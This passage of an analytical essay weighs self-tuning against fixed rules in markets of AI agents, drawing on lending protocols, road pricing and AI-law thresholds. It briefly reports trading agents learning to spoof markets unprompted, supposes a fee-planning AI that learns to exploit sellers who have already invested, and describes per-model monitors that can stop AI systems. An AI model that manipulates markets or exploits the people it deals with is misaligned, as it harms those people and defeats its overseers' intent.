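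The simulated runs should include a lasting demand shock, to test whether the rule settles at the new level, and a brief one, to test whether it overreacts. They should also include slow drift, to test whether the rule adjusts fast enough, and a signal that gets stuck. Li and Xu worked out such a case for Morpho's adaptive formula, in which borrowers have taken every deposit and none repays. Starting from 16% a year, the borrowing rate doubles about every five days and reaches its cap of 800% in just under 29 days. In the same situation, the fixed curves on Aave, Compound and Euler go straight to their highest rate and stay there.

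The test should also include delay, at the longest plausible value as well as the typical one. It should include a strategic participant that knows the update rule and plans over many updates, because a single burst of false signals is too easy a test. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) constructs a small game in which the learner adapts quickly whenever its opponent's behaviour is steady. The opponent changes its move each time the learner has caught up, so the learner never settles and the opponent's extra profit grows in proportion to the length of the game.

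### What to record

Garrone scores a run by its average performance over a final stretch of time, which works even if the system never settles. That average would miss an early slump like the AI Economist's. It would also give the same score to an Ethereum block that is always half full and to blocks that alternate between full and empty. An operator needs several figures for each run:

| Measure | How to calculate it for the audit rate |
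|---|---|
| Average outcome | Mean misreporting over the whole run, including the start |
| Worst outcome | The worst week, and the worst-treated group of sellers |
| Time to recover | Weeks after a shock until misreporting is back within a point of its target |
| Size of swings | Typical weekly change in the audit rate when nothing outside has changed |
| Manipulability | How far an owner with 1%, 10% or 30% of the trade can move the rate from its honest level, and at what profit |
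| Compliance cost | What sellers spend on audits and on changing their agents' instructions after each adjustment |

A test should report results for the worst-treated group separately, because an average can hide how badly that group is treated. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulated 240 learning agents in six loosely linked communities, where a regulator punished posts that an imperfect classifier flagged as dangerous. When the classifier wrongly flagged many harmless or productive posts, the average value that agents produced stayed at about 2.21. But another measure more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.088. It combined the cost of enforcement with errors affecting the few agents who connect the communities.

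Itkin also ran one of the few direct comparisons of adaptive and fixed enforcement. The regulator applied a multiplier to the penalties for flagged connecting agents. Three versions fixed the multiplier at 1.0, 1.35 or 1.8. A fourth used a simple learner that mostly repeated whichever of six settings, from 1.0 to 2.0, had recently earned the most reward. With many false alarms, the loss was 0.087 with the multiplier fixed at 1.0, 0.090 with it fixed at 1.8, and 0.091 with the learner.

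Itkin blames the learner's reward, which penalised false alarms but left out the harm done by punishing people after them. The number of false alarms depends on the classifier and not on the multiplier, so under this reward a higher multiplier had only benefits. This design fault should have pushed the multiplier towards 2.0, but the average was about 1.5 under every kind of classifier error. The six settings also average 1.5, so the learner may have been choosing almost at random.

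The differences are also too small to rank the four versions. Losses varied by about 0.024 between runs, and each version had 50 runs per condition. Detecting a difference of 0.003 reliably would take about 1,000 runs of each version, unless pairing runs by random seed removed much of the variation. An operator should calculate how many runs are needed before the test, because with too few, a self-tuning rule may seem to match a fixed one when it is actually worse.

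In another of Itkin's experiments, the share of runs with a constant multiplier that spiralled out of control rose from 6% at delays of up to four steps to 30% at eight, whatever the classifier's errors. Delay and classification errors had independent effects, which suggests that an operator of a similar system could use fewer runs by testing them separately.

### Lending rates, measured from both sides

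In the 2025 revision of the AgileRate study, Bastankhah and colleagues compared their adaptive controller for lending pools with the fixed curves that large platforms use. This is the most complete comparison, covering both accuracy and manipulation.

A fixed curve sets the borrowing rate $r$ from current utilization $U$, the share of deposits on loan. With a target of $U^*$,

$$r = R_1\,\frac{U}{U^*}\ \text{ up to the target,} \qquad r = R_1 + R_2\,\frac{U-U^*}{1-U^*}\ \text{ above it.}$$

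Suppose a pool has deposits of 100, a target of 80%, $R_1$ of 4% and $R_2$ of 60 points. Borrowers want to borrow $100 - 5r$, where $r$ is the interest rate in per cent. At 4% they borrow 80, so the pool is on target.

Now demand falls by 10 at every rate. A rate of 2% would bring utilization back to 80%, but the curve settles at 3.6% with utilization at 72%. It stays there until staff redraw the curve. If demand instead rises by 10, the right rate is 6% and the curve gives 5.9%, which is almost perfect because the curve is so steep above the target. In general, if the right rate moves $\Delta$ away from $R_1$, the lasting error is

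$$\frac{\Delta}{1 + a\,s/L}$$

where $a$ is how much borrowing falls per point of interest, $L$ is total deposits and $s$ is the slope of the relevant part of the curve. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this error never shrinks by itself.

Their controller uses its least-squares estimates of supply and demand to set the rate that should produce the target. After conditions change, its error shrinks in proportion to $\rho^t$, where $\rho$ is the forgetting factor and $t$ is the number of updates. At their setting of 0.85, with an update every three hours, the influence of the old conditions falls below 1% in about three and a half days. Noise leaves a small error as long as $\rho$ is below 1.

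In the next test, simulated users' supply of and demand for three kinds of digital dollar followed a year of data from Compound, a large lending platform. The table gives the mean squared error of utilization and its square root, which is easier to interpret.

| Currency | Adaptive | Compound's fixed curve | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAI | 0.0085 | 0.0141 | 9.2 against 11.9 |
| USDC | 0.0009 | 0.0079 | 3.0 against 8.9 |
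| USDT | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 1.0 against 5.7 |

The adaptive controller outperformed the fixed rule in all three pools. Its advantage was smallest in DAI, probably in part because borrowers there reacted more slowly. Their behaviour best fitted the interest rate from 78 hours earlier, while users of the other two currencies reacted within about three hours.

Two features of the test favoured the controller. The simulated users followed the same kind of straight-line supply and demand that the controller assumes. The controller was also compared with Compound's own curve rather than the best curve in hindsight, so some of its advantage may come from that curve being poorly tuned.

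The gains also depend on how fast conditions change. In simulations with mild changes, a forgetting factor of 0.99 estimated demand slightly better than 0.85. When the changes were four times as large, the error with 0.99 was nearly twice the error with 0.85 (107.6 against 58.1). In another simulation, a controller designed to maximize deposits did no better than a fixed curve once conditions changed by about 20% at every step, because what it had learned was already out of date.

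### How far one participant can move the rate

For manipulability, Bastankhah and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far a strategic borrower or lender could move each kind of rate. Let $\sigma_b$ be the borrower's share of demand, $\sigma_l$ the lender's share of deposits, $b$ the demand at a rate of zero and $B$ the demand when borrowers ignore the rate. The limits are

$$\text{adaptive: } \max\!\left\{\frac{b\,\sigma_b}{2a},\ \frac{U^*\sigma_l L}{a(2-\sigma_l)}\right\}$$

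$$\text{fixed: } \max\!\left\{\frac{B\,\sigma_b R_2}{L(1-U^*)},\ \frac{B\,\sigma_l R_2}{L(1-\sigma_l)(1-U^*)}\right\}$$

The adaptive limit has $a$ in the denominator, so it grows without bound as honest borrowers stop reacting to the rate. The fixed limit doesn't contain $a$ and stays finite.

In the example pool, with shares of 10%, the adaptive limit is 1 point of interest and the fixed limit is 26.7 points. The theorem behind the adaptive limit assumes honest borrowers who respond to the rate, while the one behind the fixed limit assumes honest users who don't respond at all. The gap between the limits therefore reflects the different populations as much as the different rules, and doesn't by itself show that the adaptive rate is far safer.

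A fair comparison tests both rules against the same move in the same population. Suppose a lender holding a tenth of the deposits withdraws them all, and the adaptive controller knows honest demand exactly. In each row, honest borrowers start with loans of 80 at 4%.

| Fall in borrowing per extra point of interest | New rate, fixed curve | New rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 20% |
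| 0.1 | 24% | 84% |
| 0 | 30.7% | No limit |

The two rules are equally exposed when borrowers are responsive, but the adaptive rule becomes far more exposed as borrowers stop reacting. The lender can profit by withdrawing only half of its deposits. In the second row, this would raise its yearly interest from 0.32 to 0.48 under the adaptive rule and to 0.36 under the fixed curve, and the lender could also lend the withdrawn half elsewhere.

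Fixed curves have a milder version of the same trade-off. Halving $R_2$ to 30 points halves the rise in the last row, from 26.7 points to 13.3, but nearly doubles the lasting error after a rise in demand, from 0.13 points to 0.24.

Bastankhah and colleagues also simulated attacks. In the more realistic attack, a borrower occasionally starts a campaign that lasts 100 updates and makes demand look up to 20 times as sensitive to the rate as it is. The ordinary controller's rate deviated from the optimum by up to 3.13 times the optimal rate, while the version that discounts outliers kept the deviation below 0.5 times. The attack was meant to lower the rate, but even a rate of zero would deviate by only 1 times the optimal rate, so the largest errors were probably rates that were far too high, which would have hurt the attacker as well. Bastankhah and colleagues report these attacks only for the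 adaptive controllers, so we can't tell from their results how a fixed curve would have done.

*A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) likewise describes dynamic rates as better for utilization but more exposed to manipulation. It cites the work of Bastankhah and colleagues and of Chitra and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### The case for fixed rules

The deepest argument for fixed rules is that they hold policymakers to their promises. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who chooses the best policy afresh in each period can get worse results than one bound in advance. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) stresses that this can happen even when the government isn't greedy and citizens' aims don't conflict.

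Suppose a seller can spend $300 adapting its agent to the marketplace and then earn $500 before fees. The operator announces total fees of $100, so both sides would gain $100. But once the seller has spent the $300, the operator can raise the fees to $400, and the seller will still stay because it earns $100 more by staying than by leaving. A seller who foresees this won't spend the $300, and both sides will get nothing, so the operator is better off if it can't change the fees.

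This argument counts against discretion more than against formulas. A published self-tuning formula that nobody can alter is also a commitment, since it fixes in advance the outcome in each circumstance. A planner that searches for the best fee each month is much closer to the operator in the example. Its search would reveal that sellers who have already invested tolerate higher fees, even if nobody had trained it to exploit them.

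A constant is also easier to plan around. A seller with a margin of 2% can sign a year-long contract if the fee is always 1.5%. It may have to refuse if the fee averages 1.2% but sometimes reaches 2.5%.

Fixed rules are also easier to check. To verify a fee from a fixed formula, a seller needs the formula and one current reading. For a rule that adds up past gaps, the seller needs every reading since the launch. For a planner, the seller needs the trained model and a way to run it.

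A fixed rule's last advantage is that it doesn't carry a bad reading forward. *Optimal risk-aware interest rates for decentralized lending protocols* (2025) distinguishes older lending rates, which depend only on current utilization, from Morpho's, which also depends on the pool's past. Suppose a software error adds 10 points to measured misreporting for one week. A fixed formula that adds half the gap between measured misreporting and the target raises the audit rate by 5 points, then lowers it again the next week. The marketplace's self-tuning formula also adds 5 points but keeps them. With a target of 2%, misreporting can never be more than 2 points below target, so the rate can fall by at most 1 point a week and needs at least five weeks to undo the error.

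### The case for adapting

Committing to a fixed number is useful only if the number is roughly right. In the example pool, the fixed curve leaves 8 of every 100 deposited dollars needlessly idle after demand falls, and the loss recurs daily until someone notices, works out a new curve and gets it approved. The operator might prefer a rule that commits to a target and adjusts the number to meet it. Fixed rules can be manipulated too, as the example of the lender who withdraws deposits shows.

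For AI agents, the strongest reason to adapt the rules is that the population can change overnight. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) organised groups of language-model agents in seven ways, each modelled on a historical government. In the Tang dynasty version, a reviewer can send a plan back for revision. In the Edo Japan version, a coordinator hands work to four units that act in parallel. Fei and colleagues tested all seven, and a single agent, with three language models on two sets of tasks.

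No structure was best for every model and task. The Tang structure scored 88.2% with MiniMax M2.5 on the shorter tasks, the highest score of all, but only 27.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Kimi K2.5 it scored 21.6%, because the reviewer kept rejecting plans, up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of 23 tasks ran out of steps. A firm that tested the structure with MiniMax and then switched its agents to Kimi would have seen the score drop sharply.

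All seven structures were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that a self-adjusting one would have done better. The table estimates the most that adaptation could gain by comparing the single structure that did best on average across the three models with the best structure for each model.

| Tasks | Best single structure | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 23 shorter tasks | 61.2% (Edo) | 81.1% |
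| 104 multi-step tasks | 43.4% (Qin-Han, a simple chain of command) | 43.6% |

Choosing well adds up to 20 points on the shorter tasks but only 0.2 on the longer ones, which is too little to justify the effort. The 20-point figure is probably an overestimate, because each score comes from a single evaluation run and the perfect chooser benefits from lucky runs. A fixed formula might also capture part of the gain. The software already includes an optional limit on consecutive rejections, which might have prevented much of the Tang structure's failure with Kimi.

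### Choosing between them

In most cases, whether a self-adjusting rule works better than a fixed one depends on four properties of the system: how fast conditions change, how concentrated the participants are, how much they change their behaviour in response to the rule, and how much harm an error does.

Speed sets how much adaptation can save. Suppose the right value of a parameter shifts every $D$ weeks. Staff take $S$ weeks to notice and correct a fixed parameter, and a self-tuning rule takes $R$ weeks. A wrong value costs $e$ per week, and adaptation adds a cost of $m$ per week through manipulation, swings and compliance. Between two shifts, the fixed rule costs $eS$ and the self-tuning rule costs $eR + mD$, so self-tuning is cheaper if

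$$\frac{m}{e} < \frac{S-R}{D}$$

With $S$ at 13 weeks and $R$ at 6:

| The right value shifts every | Self-tuning pays if its added cost is below |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Never pays |
| 13 weeks | 54% of the cost of a wrong value |
| 26 weeks | 27% |
| 2 years | 7% |

Self-tuning therefore suits changes that are too fast for staff but slow enough for the rule to learn from. The operator can work through the decision in this order:

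1. Estimate $D$, $S$ and $R$ from past records and simulations. If shifts are rare, keep a constant and review it on a schedule. If they come faster than the rule can learn, use a fixed formula that responds to current conditions.
2. Add up the share of activity under each owner, counting all of that owner's agents together. If ownership is unknown, assume that the largest plausible group acts as one.
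3. Measure how strongly everyone else responds to the parameter. If they respond weakly, a large owner can move a self-tuning rule a long way, so keep the parameter within a narrow band or use a fixed formula. If they respond strongly, manipulation is less of a problem but the step size must be small.
4. Work out the cost of the worst single error, not only the average one. If one bad week could do permanent damage, set a fixed limit that the self-tuning rule can't cross.
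5. Run the chosen rule against all three fixed opponents, with learning agents and a strategic participant. If it can't beat the fixed formula by more than the variation between runs, choose the formula, which is easier to check.

For the marketplace's three parameters, the procedure might give these answers:

| Parameter | Conditions | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Traffic changes hourly; many sellers, who respond quickly; an error causes a short delay | Self-tuning, between a minimum and a maximum |
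| Audit rate | The right rate shifts over months; one owner may have 30% of the trade; low rates invite cheating | Self-tuning above a fixed floor of 13% |
| Suspension threshold | The signal arrives weeks late; an error can put an honest seller out of business | Fixed, with scheduled reviews |

The answers hold only for the population that the operator measured.

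## Deciding who may change which parameters

Settings that suit today's agents may be wrong next month if the firms behind them switch to a new model. A formula can safely adjust some parameters, but for others a mistake would cost sellers too much. The owner of a system should therefore decide who or what may change each parameter before the system starts running.

### Three groups of parameters

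The system may change some parameters on its own, within published limits. It may propose changes to others, but a named person must approve each change. Only the owner, or the legislature if the rule is public, may change the rest.

Only the owner may change the target, the update rule and the limits. Suppose the target for misreporting in the marketplace is 2% but the actual rate is stuck at 5%. A system that could edit its own target would close the gap by raising the target to 5%, and no seller would behave any better. Limits would also fail to constrain a system that could widen them.

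For other parameters, the choice depends partly on whether the operator can undo a mistake. It can refund a fee that was too high for a day, but it can't bring back the customers a seller lost during a wrongful suspension. The choice also depends on how a change would affect people's rights, such as the right to go on trading or to have a complaint heard. Traffic changes by the hour, so a person approving every fee would always be late, which is a reason to automate such changes. If a parameter is easy to manipulate, there is more reason to involve a reviewer, who may notice a strange reading that a formula would simply act on.

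| Parameter | Can the operator undo a mistake? | What a seller stands to lose | Speed needed | Can sellers fake the signal? | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, between 0.5% and 2% | Yes, by refund | A little money | Hours | Yes, but for a small gain | The system |
| Audit rate, between 13% and 20% | Mostly | Time spent on audits | Weeks | Yes, cheaply, unless audits count by value | The system |
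| Audit rate above 20% | Partly | Much more time | Weeks | Same as above | The system proposes |
| Suspension threshold | Often not | Its business | Months | Hardly; the reviewer could | The system proposes |
| Targets, step sizes, limits, definition of misreporting | Varies | Any of the above | A year | Not applicable | The owner |

Sorting parameters one at a time can miss the ways they interact. The marketplace suspends a seller after three failed audits in 30 days. A large seller that completes 1,000 jobs in that time and makes honest mistakes in 2% of them, which auditors count as misreporting, is exactly on target. Raising the audit rate from 13% to 20% increases its chance of three or more failures from 48% to 76%. A small seller with 50 jobs and the same error rate has a chance of less than one in a thousand. By raising the audit rate, the system would make suspension much more likely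 for large sellers without changing the suspension threshold. The owner could mostly prevent this by defining the threshold as a share of audited jobs, with a minimum number of audits.

Some changes are both urgent and hard to undo. If a wave of fraud starts at midnight, the system might tighten the suspension threshold for 48 hours, after which the old value returns unless a person has confirmed the new one.

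### Planning for revision

Regulators faced the same question long before AI agents. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for American environmental, health and safety programmes that practised planned adaptation, which meant revising their rules when relevant knowledge appeared and taking steps to produce that knowledge. Few did both, but the regulation of fine particles in the air did. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, and the government paid for a large research effort on particles after the agency tightened the standard in 1997.

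The second condition is easy to neglect in a self-tuning system because the formula runs without it. The marketplace's formula needs only the weekly audit results, but the owner also needs the experts to examine 200 random jobs closely to know whether those results still track the harm.

*Adaptive Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2019) distinguishes automatic from discretionary adjustment. In automatic adjustment, the regulator specifies in advance which data will change the rule and by how much, as with Europe's carbon reserve. In discretionary adjustment, the regulator commits to gathering information and reviewing the rule, then decides what to do, as in the American air quality reviews.

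An automatic rule is faster and gives lobbyists fewer occasions to intervene, though they'll try harder to influence the formula at the start. It can respond only to situations its designers imagined, which is why European legislators have had to rewrite the reserve's thresholds. People can respond to surprises, but they can also put off a decision, as the Environmental Protection Agency has often done by missing its five-year deadline.

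### Singapore's road charges

Singapore combines published triggers with human decisions. Since 1998, its Land Transport Authority has charged drivers electronically for using busy roads, at rates that vary by place and time of day. It reviews the charges every quarter, and also for the June and December school holidays, by comparing traffic speeds with two bands:

| Road | Charge goes up | No change | Charge goes down |
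|---|---|---|---|
| Expressways | Below 45 km/h | 45 to 65 km/h | Above 65 km/h |
| Arterial roads | Below 20 km/h | 20 to 30 km/h | Above 30 km/h |

The road charge usually changes by one Singapore dollar at a time. If expressway traffic moves at 40 km/h between 8:00 and 8:30, the charge for that half-hour rises by a dollar, and drivers have about three months to adapt before the next regular review. The charge stays the same across a wide middle band of speeds, so it doesn't react to small fluctuations. The measured speed is also hard to manipulate, since a driver who wanted a lower charge would have to make thousands of other people drive faster.

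Officials have also changed the rule itself. In 2008 they doubled the usual step from 50 cents to $1 and switched from average speed to the speed that 85% of vehicles reach or exceed. If half the cars on an expressway travel at 60 km/h and half at 40, the average is 50, which is above the 45 km/h trigger, so the charge would not rise under the old measure. The new measure gives 40, so the charge goes up. Changing the measure made the rule stricter even though the trigger stayed the same, which is a reason to let only the owner redefine a signal.

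Officials can also override the formula. In April 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic, the authority suspended all the charges instead of lowering them a dollar at a time. In November 2023 it began fitting vehicles with satellite-linked units designed to replace the roadside gantries. The units could support charging by distance, but the authority said it would keep the existing kind of charge at first.

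### How AI law changes its thresholds

The best-known parameter in AI law is the European Union AI Act's training threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeded this threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to evaluate them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

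In general only the legislature can amend the Act, but the Commission may amend some parts itself, including the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the computing threshold (European Commission, 2025). Adding a new prohibition required an amending law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, that law added a ninth banned practice, which covers apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban applies from December 2026.

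The threshold does not adjust automatically. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, provides that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for instance because hardware has become more efficient. Unlike Singapore's speed bands, the article contains no figure for deciding when a change is necessary.

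Other institutions limit this power. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission must first consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period to six months. An objection from either blocks the change. Either can also revoke the power at any time, although changes already in force remain valid. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

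On 27 July 2026 the threshold was still $10^{25}$. The Commission had not changed it, and neither had the amending law that took effect that day. The Commission had been under pressure for at least a year. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*), and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal list of priorities included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

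An outdated threshold does less damage if officials can correct individual cases, and the Act allows this in both directions. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. For models that underlie AI agents, it says autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the number implies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may present its case at the same time. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end once it informs the developer; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Since June 2026, a panel of 60 independent experts has been available to advise on classification, among other matters (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*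 (2026)).

An automatic threshold would avoid the delay but would be open to manipulation. If the law set it at a tenth of the largest known training run, a company could double the threshold for everyone by doing a run twice as large, which might free its own smaller models from the extra duties. The tenth-largest run would be a safer reference, since no single company could move it far.

California gives its officials less power. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and most of the duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). The state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether these definitions are out of date, but it can only recommend changes, so the thresholds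 stay the same until the Legislature passes a bill. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025)).

According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the review exists because more developers will cross a fixed computing threshold as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test reduces this effect, because a small company that crosses the threshold takes on only the lighter duties.

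Lawmakers can also write rules that depend less on exact numbers. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Even transparency laws must define who has to comply, so they only partly solve the problem.

### Proposals to automate the revision

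Some engineers consider human review too slow and want software to do more of it. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026), the most cautious of three recent proposals, describes a system that would find every AI tool in use at a company, score each interaction for risk, and then permit, modify or block it, or refer it to a person, normally within a tenth of a second. A further layer would learn from the results, identify rules that cause too many false alarms or that people routinely bypass, and recommend changes. Authorised people would still set the policies, thresholds and exceptions.

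The argument that governance must act quickly supports only part of this design. In the case cited, attackers moved through a network in 27 seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert and cut off access. That is a good reason to let software apply an existing rule immediately, but the rule itself doesn't have to change within 27 seconds. The design has no prototype, and it was checked only by reasoning about how it would have handled three past incidents.

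Human approval can also become a formality, since a reviewer who receives 40 recommendations a week may start accepting them all. An operator could limit the number and occasionally insert a bad recommendation to see whether the reviewer rejects it. The evidence behind a recommendation also needs checking, because an owner with many agents could have them repeatedly bypass a rule until the system reports the rule as ineffective.

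The engineer Rahul Chandel goes further in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Chandel's team ran a service that sent two million messages a second across 47 national markets, and each new algorithm had to wait weeks for legal review. Under what Chandel calls autonomic governance, the system would enforce policies, adjust its own governance strategy to market conditions, and correct violations, within ethical and legal limits that people set beforehand. Chandel reports having deployed fraud controls with adaptive thresholds, and trading software that suspends a market when it detects manipulation. Chandel claims these systems have handled billions in value more reliably than manual review, but the article gives no measurements.

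Some of this software runs on code that nobody can alter, which Chandel presents as a safeguard. This stops insiders from bending the rules, but it also stops anyone from repairing a bad formula. Users of Morpho's unchangeable interest-rate formula already accept that risk.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, divide the authority among several institutions. Their design for finance places a monitor beside each AI model, where it can intervene within milliseconds. Each firm combines its monitors' reports and can throttle or stop a model. Regulators run their own software agents, which look for patterns across firms and can issue compulsory updates, such as a new limit on bias. Independent auditors check all of this.

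Kurshan and colleagues illustrate their design with spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders it intends to cancel. Earlier simulations showed that trading agents can learn to spoof without being told to, and that a detector or a change in training can discourage it. Kurshan and colleagues explain where each of these tools would fit, but they don't test the combined system.

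Layers of authority help because one institution can catch another's mistakes. But a faulty compulsory update would reach every firm at once. If it tightened a trading limit, similar agents might all sell at the same moment. A regulator could reduce this risk by trying each update on a few firms first.

| Proposal | Who changes the rules | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Software recommends; people decide | A design |
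| Communications of the ACM | Software, within limits that people set | Deployed components, without published measurements |
| Kurshan and colleagues | Firms and regulators, each for their own layer | A design, with parts that others tested separately |

For the marketplace, the first approach suits the suspension threshold and the second suits the fee. The third becomes useful once several marketplaces share the same sellers, because no single operator could see everything a seller does.

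### Notice, equal treatment, appeal and accountability

A seller can't plan around a rule that changed an hour ago. The operator can solve much of this problem by publishing the formula and its limits. If the fee always stays between 0.5% and 2%, a seller can price a job for the worst case. The operator can also charge the fee that applied when the parties agreed on the job. Advance notice of each change would be fairer, but it adds delay to the feedback loop, so each adjustment must be smaller. The operator should announce the audit rate but not which jobs it will check.

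Changing parameters also means that people who behave identically may get different treatment. Suppose a marketplace suspends a seller for failing three audits in May. In June it raises the threshold to four, and another seller with three failures keeps trading. Rechecking all current suspensions whenever the threshold is loosened is a better answer to the first seller than the usual reply that both sellers faced the same published procedure. Deliberate experiments, such as auditing two random groups at different rates, raise the same objection, but they are easier to justify if the difference is small and the groups swap places.

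An appeal is harder when the parameter has changed before reviewers hear the case. The seller needs to know which values applied at the time and what evidence the system used. If the appeal succeeds, the operator may also have to correct the parameter. Suppose reviewers overturn 10 failures from a week in which the marketplace audited 400 jobs. Misreporting that week was 2.5 percentage points lower than the formula assumed. With a step size of 0.5, the formula set the audit rate 1.25 percentage points too high, and the error carries into later weeks. An appeal should therefore be able to change the signal as well as the seller's record.

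Accountability is the hardest of the four. When a formula raises a fee, staff can blame the formula, and its designers can blame the data. A commenter on Chandel's article objected that governance requires a separation of powers, and compared self-governing systems to companies that write and enforce their own laws. The commenter also doubted that logs and explanations help when software decides faster than anyone can check.

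Chandel replied that people would define the rules and the software would carry them out. The proposal was for routine work such as fraud detection, and in high-stakes cases the system would have to stop and refer the decision to a person. This answers much of the objection, but it narrows the original idea, because software that only carries out human rules doesn't choose its own governance strategy. If the software does adjust its strategy, somebody has to be accountable for the adjustments. The owner could name one person for each self-tuning parameter, treat every automatic change as that person's decision, and have someone outside the team check the results.

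### The record and the conditions for stopping

None of these replies works without a good record. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 survey in which half of organisations couldn't produce a complete record of access to their AI systems within one business day. For each update, the marketplace should be able to produce something like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Audit rate from 14% to 15%, effective Monday |
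| Reading | 16 of 400 audited jobs misreported (4%) |
| Calculation | 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 point |
| Version | Third version of the formula, target 2% |
| Authority | Automatic, within limits; name of the responsible person |
| Later corrections | Any failures that reviewers overturned, and the effect on the rate |

The version matters because the formula may change too. Kurshan and colleagues would link every decision to the policy in force when the system made it. The log should also include weeks without a change and times when a limit blocked a change, since a formula that keeps hitting its limit is probably badly tuned.

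Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi would store such records in a chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry would break its match with the next. This protects the record from later editing, but a reading that was false when it was logged would remain in the record.

Limits on how much a parameter can change should be set over both short and long periods. A cap of one point a week still allows 13 points in a quarter. Someone who pushes the audit rate down by half a point a week would never reach the weekly cap, but would reach a quarterly cap of three points after six weeks. At that point a person should look at the cause before allowing any further change.

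The operator also needs a fallback, a constant setting that takes over when the self-tuning rule can't be trusted. Several events could trigger it:

- The signal is missing, or its value is implausible.
- The parameter has stayed at a limit for four updates.
- The parameter has reversed direction six times in a row. If the readings were pure noise, a weekly rule would give roughly one false alarm of this kind a year.
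- The independent check of random jobs no longer agrees with the signal.

Freezing the parameter at its latest value would be simpler, but that value may already reflect weeks of false readings. The fallback also must not be too lenient. If the audit rate normally lies between 13% and 20% and the fallback is 10%, a dishonest seller gains by sabotaging the signal. A fallback of 16% removes most of that incentive. The operator should test the fallback briefly each quarter, because a setting that worked at launch may not suit the current population.

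Finally, the tuning rule should expire after a year unless its owner tests it again against fixed alternatives and renews it. If the rule lapses, the fallback takes over. For a marketplace, this is safer than the default for the European Commission's power over the computing threshold, which continues unless somebody objects. The owner should start the tests about three months before the deadline, or it may renew the rule because there is no time left to do anything else.

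A fixed expiry date may still come too late, because firms can move their agents to a new model in a day. The owner could therefore have the rule also lapse 30 days after more than a third of the trade has moved to models that the operator hasn't tested.
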